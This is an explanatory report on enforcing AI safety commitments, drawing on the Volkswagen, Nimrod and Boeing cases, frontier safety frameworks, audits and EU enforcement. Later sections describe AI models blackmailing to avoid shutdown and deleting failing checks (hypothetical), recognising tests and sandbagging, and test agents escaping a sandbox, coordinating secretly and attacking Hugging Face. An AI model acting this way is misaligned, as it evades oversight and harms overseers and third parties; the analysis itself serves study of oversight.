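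In April 2025 the Commission imposed its first fines under the Digital Markets Act. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying for a subscription and accepting personalized advertising. Each fine was far below 1% of the company's revenue, but the Commission also threatened daily penalties if the companies did not comply within 60 days.

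Apple loosened its rules just before that deadline, added new fees for developers who used the looser rules, and appealed. Meta later agreed to offer European users a version with less personalized advertising from January 2026. Both companies changed their products, though Apple's new fees protected part of the income at stake. The deadline probably mattered more than the fines, because the companies would owe those whatever they did next.

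Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025, partly because its blue check marks misled users about whether anyone had verified an account. The Commission had gotten a quicker result from TikTok without a fine. In April 2024 it opened an investigation into TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards program in the EU because TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction before launching it. TikTok gave up little by halting the program, which was small and new. It did so within days, and in August it made a binding commitment not to bring the program back.

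## Case reports: companies that passed review while the hazard remained

After a scandal or a fatal accident, investigators can read a company's internal messages and question its engineers. Their reports explain how a product passed review while still dangerous, which statistics on thousands of companies can't do. The best-documented cases concern cars and aircraft, so they apply to AI companies only by analogy. But the reviewers in those cases depended on information the companies controlled, as the AI Office will if it mainly reads documents.

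### Volkswagen's clean test results

US regulators test a car's emissions in a laboratory by running it on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed this test from model year 2009 onward, with readings within the limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), a harmful group of pollutants.

The same cars emitted up to 40 times as much NOx on the road as the standard allowed. According to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, engineers began designing the engine in 2006 and realized that they could not meet the new standard with a car that enough Americans would buy. They wrote software that recognized the test's published speed pattern, ran the emissions controls properly during the test, and cut them back substantially the rest of the time.

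Independent rechecks in Gujarat exposed auditors who had reported false numbers, but Volkswagen's laboratory readings were accurate, so a second laboratory that repeated the test would have confirmed them. AI models that behave differently when tested raise the same problem, because repeating a test may not show how they behave in use.

Around 2012, parts in some of the cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that the testing mode was straining the exhaust system. According to prosecutors, the engineers explained the software to senior managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. In 2014 the engineers had the software check the steering wheel's angle, which helped it detect when a car was on rollers. They installed this update in cars already on the road, and the company told regulators and customers that it would improve durability and emissions.

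Outsiders found the gap by measuring emissions on the road. In March 2014, West Virginia University published a study, commissioned by the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, that found large differences between road and laboratory readings. Regulators then tested the cars themselves and sent Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, employees replied with data and presentations that blamed innocent technical faults. Questions alone would probably have produced only more paperwork, but the regulators could keep pressing because they had road measurements that Volkswagen's answers didn't explain.

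Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017. The court accepted a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. The company also paid $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion. The US total was about $20 billion, or $34,000 for each of the 590,000 cars. The Local put the earlier settlements at $17.5 billion, which would bring the total to nearly $22 billion. Fines and lawsuits in other countries added to the company's costs.

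The laws that set these large penalties were already in force while Volkswagen was selling the cars. If cheating earned the company $3,000 per car, a 9% chance of losing $34,000 per car would have made it unprofitable. The people who approved the software must have thought the chance was lower, or cared more about their own careers than about the company's expected losses. The threat of a large penalty may also have encouraged them to keep hiding the software, because each year of sales made a confession more expensive.

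The settlement required Volkswagen to reform its corporate governance and accept an outside monitor for at least three years. The company also had to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating. The road tests are probably the better safeguard, because ordinary driving doesn't follow a published pattern that software can recognize.

### A safety case for an aircraft with no fire protection

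A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in particular conditions. British rules introduced in 2002 required one for every military aircraft, including the Nimrod, a reconnaissance plane that the Royal Air Force had flown for more than 30 years. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared most of the Nimrod's safety case, and a team at the Ministry of Defence finished it in 2005. The defense company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

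The document described the aircraft inaccurately. The table compares some of its statements about one compartment with what the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* reports about the real plane.

| Subject | Safety case | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Fire protection | A detection and suppression system reduced the danger | The compartment had neither |
| Hot-air duct | In use only while the engines started | Routinely in use throughout the flight |
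| Insulation on the duct | Kept the surface cooler than the air inside | Had gaps, and was missing or in poor condition in places |
| Leaks from a fuel coupling | One in a million flying hours | About one a fortnight in operational aircraft by 2006 |

On September 2, 2006, the Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling, run back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped into a compartment and touched a hot duct. Possibly no part of the aircraft had failed, because the duct and the overflow valve both worked as designed.

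The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review. In its summary, reproduced as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had listed the fire hazard but not properly assessed it, and left it "open" along with 40% of all the hazards on the list. The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

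Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that officials signed off the Nimrod safety case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Very few people at the aircraft's home base knew it existed. The crews could have corrected its statement about the duct, and the mechanics its statement about leaks.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for three decades. People who believed this saw the safety case as a record of what they already knew. He also found that at the handover meetings BAE Systems deliberately concealed from its customer how many hazards remained open. But its reports listed them as open, so a careful reader would have noticed. The safety case could have failed the same way even if everyone had been honest.

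Fines work less well against this kind of failure than against Volkswagen's, because people who sincerely believe a product is safe don't think they are committing a violation. A large fine for leaving hazards open might have led BAE Systems to investigate them, or simply to mark them as closed.

The case also supports Coglianese and Lazer's argument for requiring companies to plan. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them much shorter, and having the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write them. He also criticized auditors for checking the process that produced a safety case instead of its substance.

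The consequences for those responsible were mild. A victim's father, quoted by the law firm Irwin Mitchell in *Jury Finds In Favour Of Family Over Aircraft Accident In Afghanistan*, said the ministry accepted full liability in 2007 and promised compensation. No senior officer was prosecuted. In *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims*, Owen reports a bereaved mother's account that nearly everyone military investigators asked for a statement had refused to cooperate. Haddon-Cave had learned far more than those investigators through his review, which could not punish anyone.

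Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in a statement that the ministry had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations. The ministry also set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Years later, despite the fourteen deaths and the scathing report, the regulator found that safety cases were still "all too often" just a store of evidence, with no argument connecting it to the claim that the aircraft was safe.

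An AI developer could repeat the mistakes of the Nimrod safety assessment without any bad intent. Its risk assessment might rely on a filter that runs in its chatbot but not in the version it sells to other businesses. Someone with no special skill in testing models could find this error by comparing the document with the product, just as anyone who looked inside the Nimrod's compartment could have seen that it had no fire suppression system.

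### Boeing before and after its first penalty

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. In 2015, Boeing employees told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group responsible for pilot training requirements that MCAS could activate only in a sharp, high-speed turn, which passenger flights would not normally make.

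Boeing later extended MCAS to nearly the whole speed range, including speeds around takeoff and landing. It told the FAA officials who judge whether an aircraft is airworthy, but not the training group. According to a statement of facts that Boeing accepted, included in the US Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), one of the company's senior technical pilots noticed the change in a simulator in November 2016. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Neither corrected the mistake, and the pilot asked the training group to delete MCAS from its report.

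The group's 2017 report did not mention MCAS, and neither did the pilots' manuals. The report required training that a pilot could complete on a tablet in a few hours, instead of sessions in a full flight simulator.

A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. MCAS had activated on both flights. The training group learned how widely MCAS operated only after the first crash.

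In January 2021 Boeing signed a deferred prosecution agreement under which it paid a criminal penalty of $243.6 million and agreed to pay $1.77 billion to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. The penalty equaled what Boeing had gained by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain can't deter a risk-neutral company unless it is certain to be caught. The three payments totaled about ten times the gain, but 90% was compensation, so Boeing would have owed much less if the deception had been discovered before any crash.

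The penalty was about 0.4% of Boeing's 2020 revenue of roughly $58 billion. A 3% ceiling, as in the AI Act, would have allowed a fine of $1.7 billion.

Boeing also promised a compliance program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. Prosecutors later acknowledged that it had taken "considerable steps". It appointed its first global chief compliance officer in 2020 and introduced rules for communicating with regulators and mandatory training on being open with them.

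In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had failed to install critical bolts. Claims Journal's *Boeing at Risk of Prosecution for Breaking Deal Over Crashes* notes that this happened two days before the three-year agreement was due to expire. In May the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by not sufficiently extending its anti-fraud program to manufacturing and quality control. It gave these examples:

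- Boeing's own assessments had found that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver unsafe aircraft, but senior executives put a higher priority on moving planes through the factory.
- Workers who removed a part were supposed to record it so that someone would check the reinstallation. Boeing received numerous reports that they had not done so.
- Mechanics and inspectors stamped records to confirm that they had finished a task properly. Boeing received hundreds of reports of improper stamping, and in April 2024 it disclosed false stamps at its 787 factory in South Carolina.

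Boeing relied on these records when it certified to the FAA that each aircraft was airworthy. It responded to the reports about stamping with training and reminders, but did too little to test whether they worked. The employees who made the false stamps did not understand the policy. Chen and Soltes had warned about companies' habit of delivering training without measuring its effect.

Boeing said that it had honored the agreement. Prosecutors decided that it had not, and the agreement let them do so without a court. Poor factory records are also a different failing from misleading the FAA about MCAS. The evidence is consistent with Boeing having improved its communication with regulators, which it had been punished for, while doing much less about its factories. It might have done even less without the penalty. An AI developer fined for misreporting its biological tests might become careful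 about those reports while its cybersecurity remained weak.

In July 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and accept an independent monitor. It also agreed to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety over three years, about 75% more per year than it had planned to spend on compliance in 2024. The plea never took effect, and prosecutors instead agreed to drop the case in return for further payments and spending on compliance. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request, although he disagreed with the decision (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

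Boeing avoided a conviction even after prosecutors declared that it had breached its agreement, which probably makes other companies take the threat behind such agreements less seriously. Private lawsuits have had mixed results. Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that in 2026 a Delaware court dismissed a case against current and former directors and officers over the problems that led to the panel blowout. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* reports that a victim's family was preparing for a third federal jury trial over the Ethiopian crash.

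### The cases nobody investigates

These reports prove that a dangerous product can pass a serious review, and they explain how. They can't show how often it happens, because investigators looked closely only after people had died or outsiders had measured something suspicious. No one writes a similar report when a safety case leads an engineer to install a fire extinguisher that prevents a fire, or when a carmaker's lawyers talk its engineers out of cheating by pointing to the possible fine.

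Case reports could be identical whether fines prevent most hazards or none. Suppose two industries would each have 100 hidden hazards without fines. In the first, fines prevent 90 hazards and investigators find three of the remaining ten. In the second, fines prevent none and investigators find three of the 100. The public learns of three scandals in each industry. To distinguish the two, someone would have to check a random sample of approved products, including ones that nobody suspects.

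## AI companies' safety documents and test results compared with model behavior

Nobody has checked a random sample of released AI models for hidden hazards, so outsiders depend mainly on documents that the developers write themselves. Besides its safety framework, a company usually publishes a system card with each new model, reporting its tests and their results. Both documents can be accurate without showing how the model behaves once millions of people use it. They can also be incomplete. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the law lets companies redact parts of what they publish if they can justify it on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

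### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept, such as a number of deaths. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

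Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Meta got 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. The table shows the results for the four equally weighted groups of criteria. Its last column gives the score a company would get if it adopted the best existing clause on every criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Best clauses combined |
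|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Setting limits and measuring against them | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since the older industries developed their practices over decades. But the imaginary company would score three times the median using only clauses that some developer has already published.

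Many of the gaps make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. No framework sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of attempts to get around them succeed. None specifies what probability of disaster the company would accept. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody has listed yet, and the other three scored at most 10%. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write.

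Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, and they acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. Sixteen of the 65 best scores went to companies outside the five leading developers. One possible reason is that a company without dangerous models can easily make ambitious promises, because it will rarely have to act on them.

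Rankings also change when the assessor looks beyond the frameworks. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in Stelling and colleagues' assessment, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts factors such as safety research and system cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues work or worked at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which they ranked third with 24%. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check it.

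### What OpenAI's framework obliges OpenAI to do

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025. It uses affordance theory, which psychologists developed to describe what an object allows or invites a person to do. For each clause, the paper considers whether the wording demands, requests, encourages, allows, discourages or rules out an action.

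An analysis of OpenAI's safety framework found that it makes many requests but no demands. The framework requests tests for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. These fall within only a few of the 24 categories in an MIT catalog of AI risks. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, but the chief executive may reject the group's advice or decide without it, and the board can reverse the chief executive's decision. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system, provided it announces the change, keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judges that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully.

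Coggins and colleagues found no demands in the framework partly because of their method. They describe the framework as materially "nothing more than a PDF file", and by that standard no voluntary policy could demand anything. SB 53 has since given such documents legal force, which makes the finding about the chief executive more important. If the framework lets the chief executive overrule the safety staff, releasing a model against their advice probably doesn't violate it.

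Coggins and colleagues are less convincing when they conclude that the framework "encourages" the release of models with medium-level dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had dropped the "low" and "medium" ratings because they played no part in its decisions, and dropping them permits such releases but hardly encourages them.

### Why vague promises are safer to publish

SB 53 doesn't specify which standards or methods a company's safety framework must contain, but the company must follow whatever it writes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Suppose outside testers get past each of two developers' filters in 3% of attempts. One developer had promised to keep the figure below 1%, and the other had promised "robust" protection. Only the first has clearly broken the law, although their models are equally safe.

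Each precise promise also adds to the risk of a violation. If a framework contains ten, and the company has a 5% chance of accidentally breaking each one in a given year, its chance of at least one violation that year is 40%. A cautious lawyer would advise replacing most of them with vaguer phrases like "as appropriate".

A dispute in February 2026 shows how unclear wording in a safety framework can help a company defend itself. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for hacking ability. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by leaving out safeguards that its framework required for such models. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI denied this but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary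 only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a critical account, notes that OpenAI also said it had no robust way to assess that ability.

OpenAI may have intended the narrower reading from the start, but an outsider can't tell from the text. The Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the company had misinterpreted its own document. The same problem arose after the OpenAI incidents of July 2026, when critics told Fortune (2026) that the models involved seemed to have reached the framework's highest danger level.

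Before passing the bill, California's legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted misleading statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A company with a vague framework can more easily argue that its reading of the framework was reasonable.

A $1 million fine is too small to give a leading AI developer, by itself, much reason to keep its safety commitments vague. The developer has more to fear from a lawsuit in which the state obtains its internal messages, or from news reports that it broke its own safety rules. Any law that enforces companies' safety commitments creates those risks, however small the fine.

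Larger fines would make precise promises even riskier for companies, unless the law also required a minimum of precision. The EU comes closer to requiring this, because its Code of Practice sets criteria that a signatory's framework can be too vague to meet. In the United States, ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, called in August 2026 for the law to go further, according to Fortune (2026). If every developer had to make the same precise promises, none would be at a disadvantage for making them, although an expert told Fortune that stricter rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors.

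### Promises that companies have withdrawn

Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two frameworks and found that both had become vaguer. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI that speeds up AI research substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 pace. The next version removed the number and used "historical rates" as the comparison. The company also changed a statement that it "will" update its safety arguments in light of further testing to say that it "may". xAI dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. Its draft had included numerical limits on dangerous capabilities, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's limits on hacking.

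One would expect these changes if companies feared being held to their words. But both companies published their new versions before Newsom signed SB 53, xAI in August 2025 and Google DeepMind on September 22, a week before the signing. Their lawyers may have anticipated the law or prepared for the EU's rules. The companies may also have wanted freedom to release models sooner, or decided the old limits measured the wrong thing. Neither company explained its changes clearly enough for outsiders to know the reason.

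Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. The old policy set capability thresholds and the safeguards each required. It committed Anthropic to pausing development and release if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, though a clause let the company relax the safeguards if rivals did not have equivalent ones. The new policy drops the commitment to pause and turns the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

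Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. Its tests could no longer clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, models passed most of the quick tests, but this did not prove they were dangerous. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. An executive also told TIME, as Semafor reports, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

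Williams and Freund describe a further reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Reaching a threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. This resembles Arlen's argument about companies that avoid discovering their own violations. The threat came from Anthropic's own policy rather than a regulator, but the effect on candor would be much the same.

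None of these reasons involves penalties. The early-release example suggests why a fine may not have been needed to explain the decision: keeping up with rivals can be worth far more than any fine California could impose. SB 53 also did not stop the change, because it lets companies revise their frameworks.

The penalties may have affected which document Anthropic puts its promises in. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy instead because they found it more comprehensive. If California enforces only the compliance framework, Anthropic risks a fine mainly for breaking the less comprehensive document. A company that feared the penalty would divide its promises this way, but so would one that wanted a legal document it didn't have to amend often.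 The voluntary policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), went through four more versions by July 8.

Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, say its new policy did not lower any existing safeguards. The policy also added reports on overall risk every three to six months, which cover some models that only employees use. Williams and Freund consider these reports valuable but note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work, since outside review is mandatory only in narrow circumstances.

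Anthropic's account also contains some evidence that such documents can change what a company does. The company says it built increasingly accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical content to comply with its old policy, and put the safeguards into use in May 2025. At the time, it faced no legal fine for breaking that policy. This evidence is self-reported, and Anthropic might have built the filters anyway. But it fits Coglianese and Lazer's argument that a written plan can help the people inside a company who want to do the work.

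### How a model can pass a test without behaving better

A developer trains a model by adjusting it until its answers to many examples score well. If the examples closely resemble a test, the model may learn to handle that kind of question without acquiring the general tendency the test is supposed to measure. Suppose that in a test, a model can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. After training on a few hundred similar stories, the model might refuse every time it reads about blackmail, but still secretly delete failing checks when a programmer asks it to fix some software.

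In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that training an older Claude model on cases like those in a test of its conduct improved its score on that test but not its behavior in separate audits. Other training carried over to quite different situations. A model that had practiced advising people with ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving in a test that put the model itself into fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents explaining the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

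A regulator who sees only a good score therefore can't tell whether training improved the model's conduct widely or mostly improved the score. If a fine depended on one published test, the developer would have a reason to choose whatever training raised that score at the lowest cost. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this choice, and Kutasov and colleagues show that training that mostly improves the score is technically possible, at least in the models they studied. Their experiments didn't involve fines, so they don't show that companies respond to penalties this way.

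Since 2025, researchers inside and outside the leading companies have repeatedly found that advanced models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use. Some models' written reasoning includes remarks that a situation looks artificial, and some models behave better when they classify a situation as a test. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it. The developer may then publish misleading test results in good faith.

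If a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 difficult situations, but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the measured rate will be one in 10,000. Running ten times as many tests would make the developer more confident in that figure without correcting it.

A model that recognizes it is being tested can also distort tests of ability. Stelling and colleagues cite research showing that models can deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that hid its knowledge of biology might stay below the threshold at which the company had promised stronger safeguards. Developers can look for sandbagging by reading a model's reasoning, examining its internal workings, or comparing test results with records of real use, but outsiders who have only the system card cannot.

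A series of releases without a disaster can make weak tests look better than they are. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) compare this to NASA's experience before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen seal damage on earlier flights, but each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues argue that an AI company could complete all its safety processes and still drift toward an accident. They recommend requiring fresh evidence of safety for each new generation of models. They chose their three case studies because investigators had documented the disasters thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases can't show how often such drift ends in failure.

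### What an auditor would have to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four levels of outside audit for the leading developers. Each level gives the auditor more time and access than the one before, so the audit relies less on trust. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
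| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one model, with safety filters on or off, and a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Partial access to models' internal workings, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, secret systems, sophisticated fraud |
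| 3 | Years, possibly several million dollars a year | All models, all relevant staff and decisions, and internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Continuous, possibly several million dollars a year | Also tamper-evident records, checks of the computer hardware, short-notice inspections | Completely new methods of evasion |

An auditor at the lowest level can test a model directly and discover that it writes working attack software, but has to take the company's word for most of what happens inside the company. Checking whether the company does what its documents say therefore requires at least the second level. At that level, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests to see whether they give the reported results, checks that the audited model is the one customers are using, and compares the records of a release decision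 with the official procedure.

Documents alone can't establish any of these things. A system card may report good results and omit a bad one. A risk assessment may describe a filter that a product team later switched off. Even an outside audit may examine little beyond the paperwork. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored committed the company to an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that the right people received a report without checking whether its conclusions were correct.

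A second-level audit might cost about as much as California's maximum fine for one violation, so money is not the main obstacle for the largest companies. Brundage and colleagues worried more about the shortage of qualified auditors, the protection of trade secrets and the companies' weak incentives to take part. They considered the first level achievable immediately and expected the second to be feasible by mid-2026. The upper two levels still needed new technology.

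Many of the more than forty coauthors work for organizations that test, audit or insure AI systems and would gain business from the proposal. That is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend, but it doesn't weaken their account of what a brief audit would miss. The false reports in Gujarat show that giving auditors access is not enough if companies choose and pay them.

The European Commission's powers of access already go well beyond the first level, but California and New York don't require developers to admit any outside assessor.

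### When following the guidance is enough

A strict duty can become milder once a regulator explains how to comply with it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in data protection and British financial regulation. In theory, companies in these fields must achieve certain outcomes, whatever the reason for a failure. But regulators publish guidance on what companies should do, and their enforcement policies often state or imply that a company that followed the guidance will only have to correct the failure for the future. The guidance mostly concerns internal controls, which can reduce risk but never eliminate it, so regulators find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. In practice the duty becomes one of "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but falls some way short of an absolute obligation.

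Reed and colleagues make a different argument about the AI Act, which prescribes processes more than outcomes. They say compliance tends to become a "tick-box activity". A regulator can verify that a company ran a test and completed the documentation without judging whether either was any good. This criticism seems too sweeping for the most capable models, because someone has to judge whether an evaluation is "state-of-the-art". Microsoft, which has an interest in how governments regulate AI, funded the research.

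The duty to mitigate systemic risks could still soften. The AI Office will find it awkward to fine a developer that carefully followed the Code of Practice, even if its model caused harm. Fines of up to 3% of revenue would then fall mainly on companies that ignored the Code or lied about following it.

This doesn't necessarily make models less safe, since in Shavell's analysis a company has more reason to take proper care if doing so lets it escape liability. But much depends on what the AI Office accepts as proof. Good writing may be enough if the office accepts a company's description of its own tests, but the company needs safeguards that work if the office insists that outsiders try to break them without warning.

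## Enforcement against AI companies since August 2026 and how they responded

The AI Office gained the power to fine model providers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal questions later that month. By early December it had fined nobody, relying instead on companies' written answers. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January into the two companies, whose models broke into other organizations' computers during tests. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

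### Questions to more than thirty companies

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports that date. It reported on August 26 that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said in an interview that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week.

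*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the EU sent the requests to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Most were apparently asked only about their paperwork. Euractiv reports that more than 30 received questions about copyright because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal inquiries. Virkkunen confirmed safety questions only for some developers of the most advanced models. She said others received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

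The safety questions covered three subjects:

- how a developer protects its models and computers, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access outside evaluators get, and what the developer does with their recommendations;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen later added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

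A developer can answer all of this in writing, but some answers are harder to fake than others. A lawyer can describe a monitoring system even if it barely works. However, the company has to name the outside evaluators' recommendations to say which ones it followed, and the evaluators can contradict a false answer.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, infers that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked which duties apply to them, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or complied with its contents some other way. A legal department can do nearly all of that. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to evaluate their models and mitigate the risks.

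The AI Office has also opened channels that don't depend on a company's own account, including a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a way for businesses that build on a model to report problems. These could make detection more likely, though someone has to follow up the reports. At the end of July the EU gave the AI Office an enforcement team of 38 people, according to *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026). Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 people by 2030.

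### The Hugging Face attack

In July, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack in a sandbox, a test environment that should have been cut off from the outside world. Agents running on these models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

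OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21. The independent evaluator METR investigated it in August and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into three organizations during cybersecurity tests.

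Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, officials said in a news report carried by Euronext. They did so just before the Commission gained the power to issue fines, and they knew that date was close. But OpenAI in particular had little hope of keeping the matter quiet, since Hugging Face had detected the attack itself.

Constantin, citing a Euronews article, reports that the AI Office judged the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. The office then sent formal requests, which Stanciuc dates to October. These may include the August requests, because a Commission spokesperson said on November 25 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each received a total of two requests and had answered both. The last answers had arrived on November 24.

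The follow-up questions deal more directly with real safety effort. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists questions about how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. It has not published the answers, and its spokesperson refused to disclose even the number of incidents, according to 黃.

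### Does the AI Act cover a model nobody has released?

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good legal defense. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The Act also defines a "provider" as a company that places a model on the EU market. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) concludes from these definitions that the duties to evaluate a model, report incidents and keep it secure may not apply to a dangerous model that a company only uses internally.

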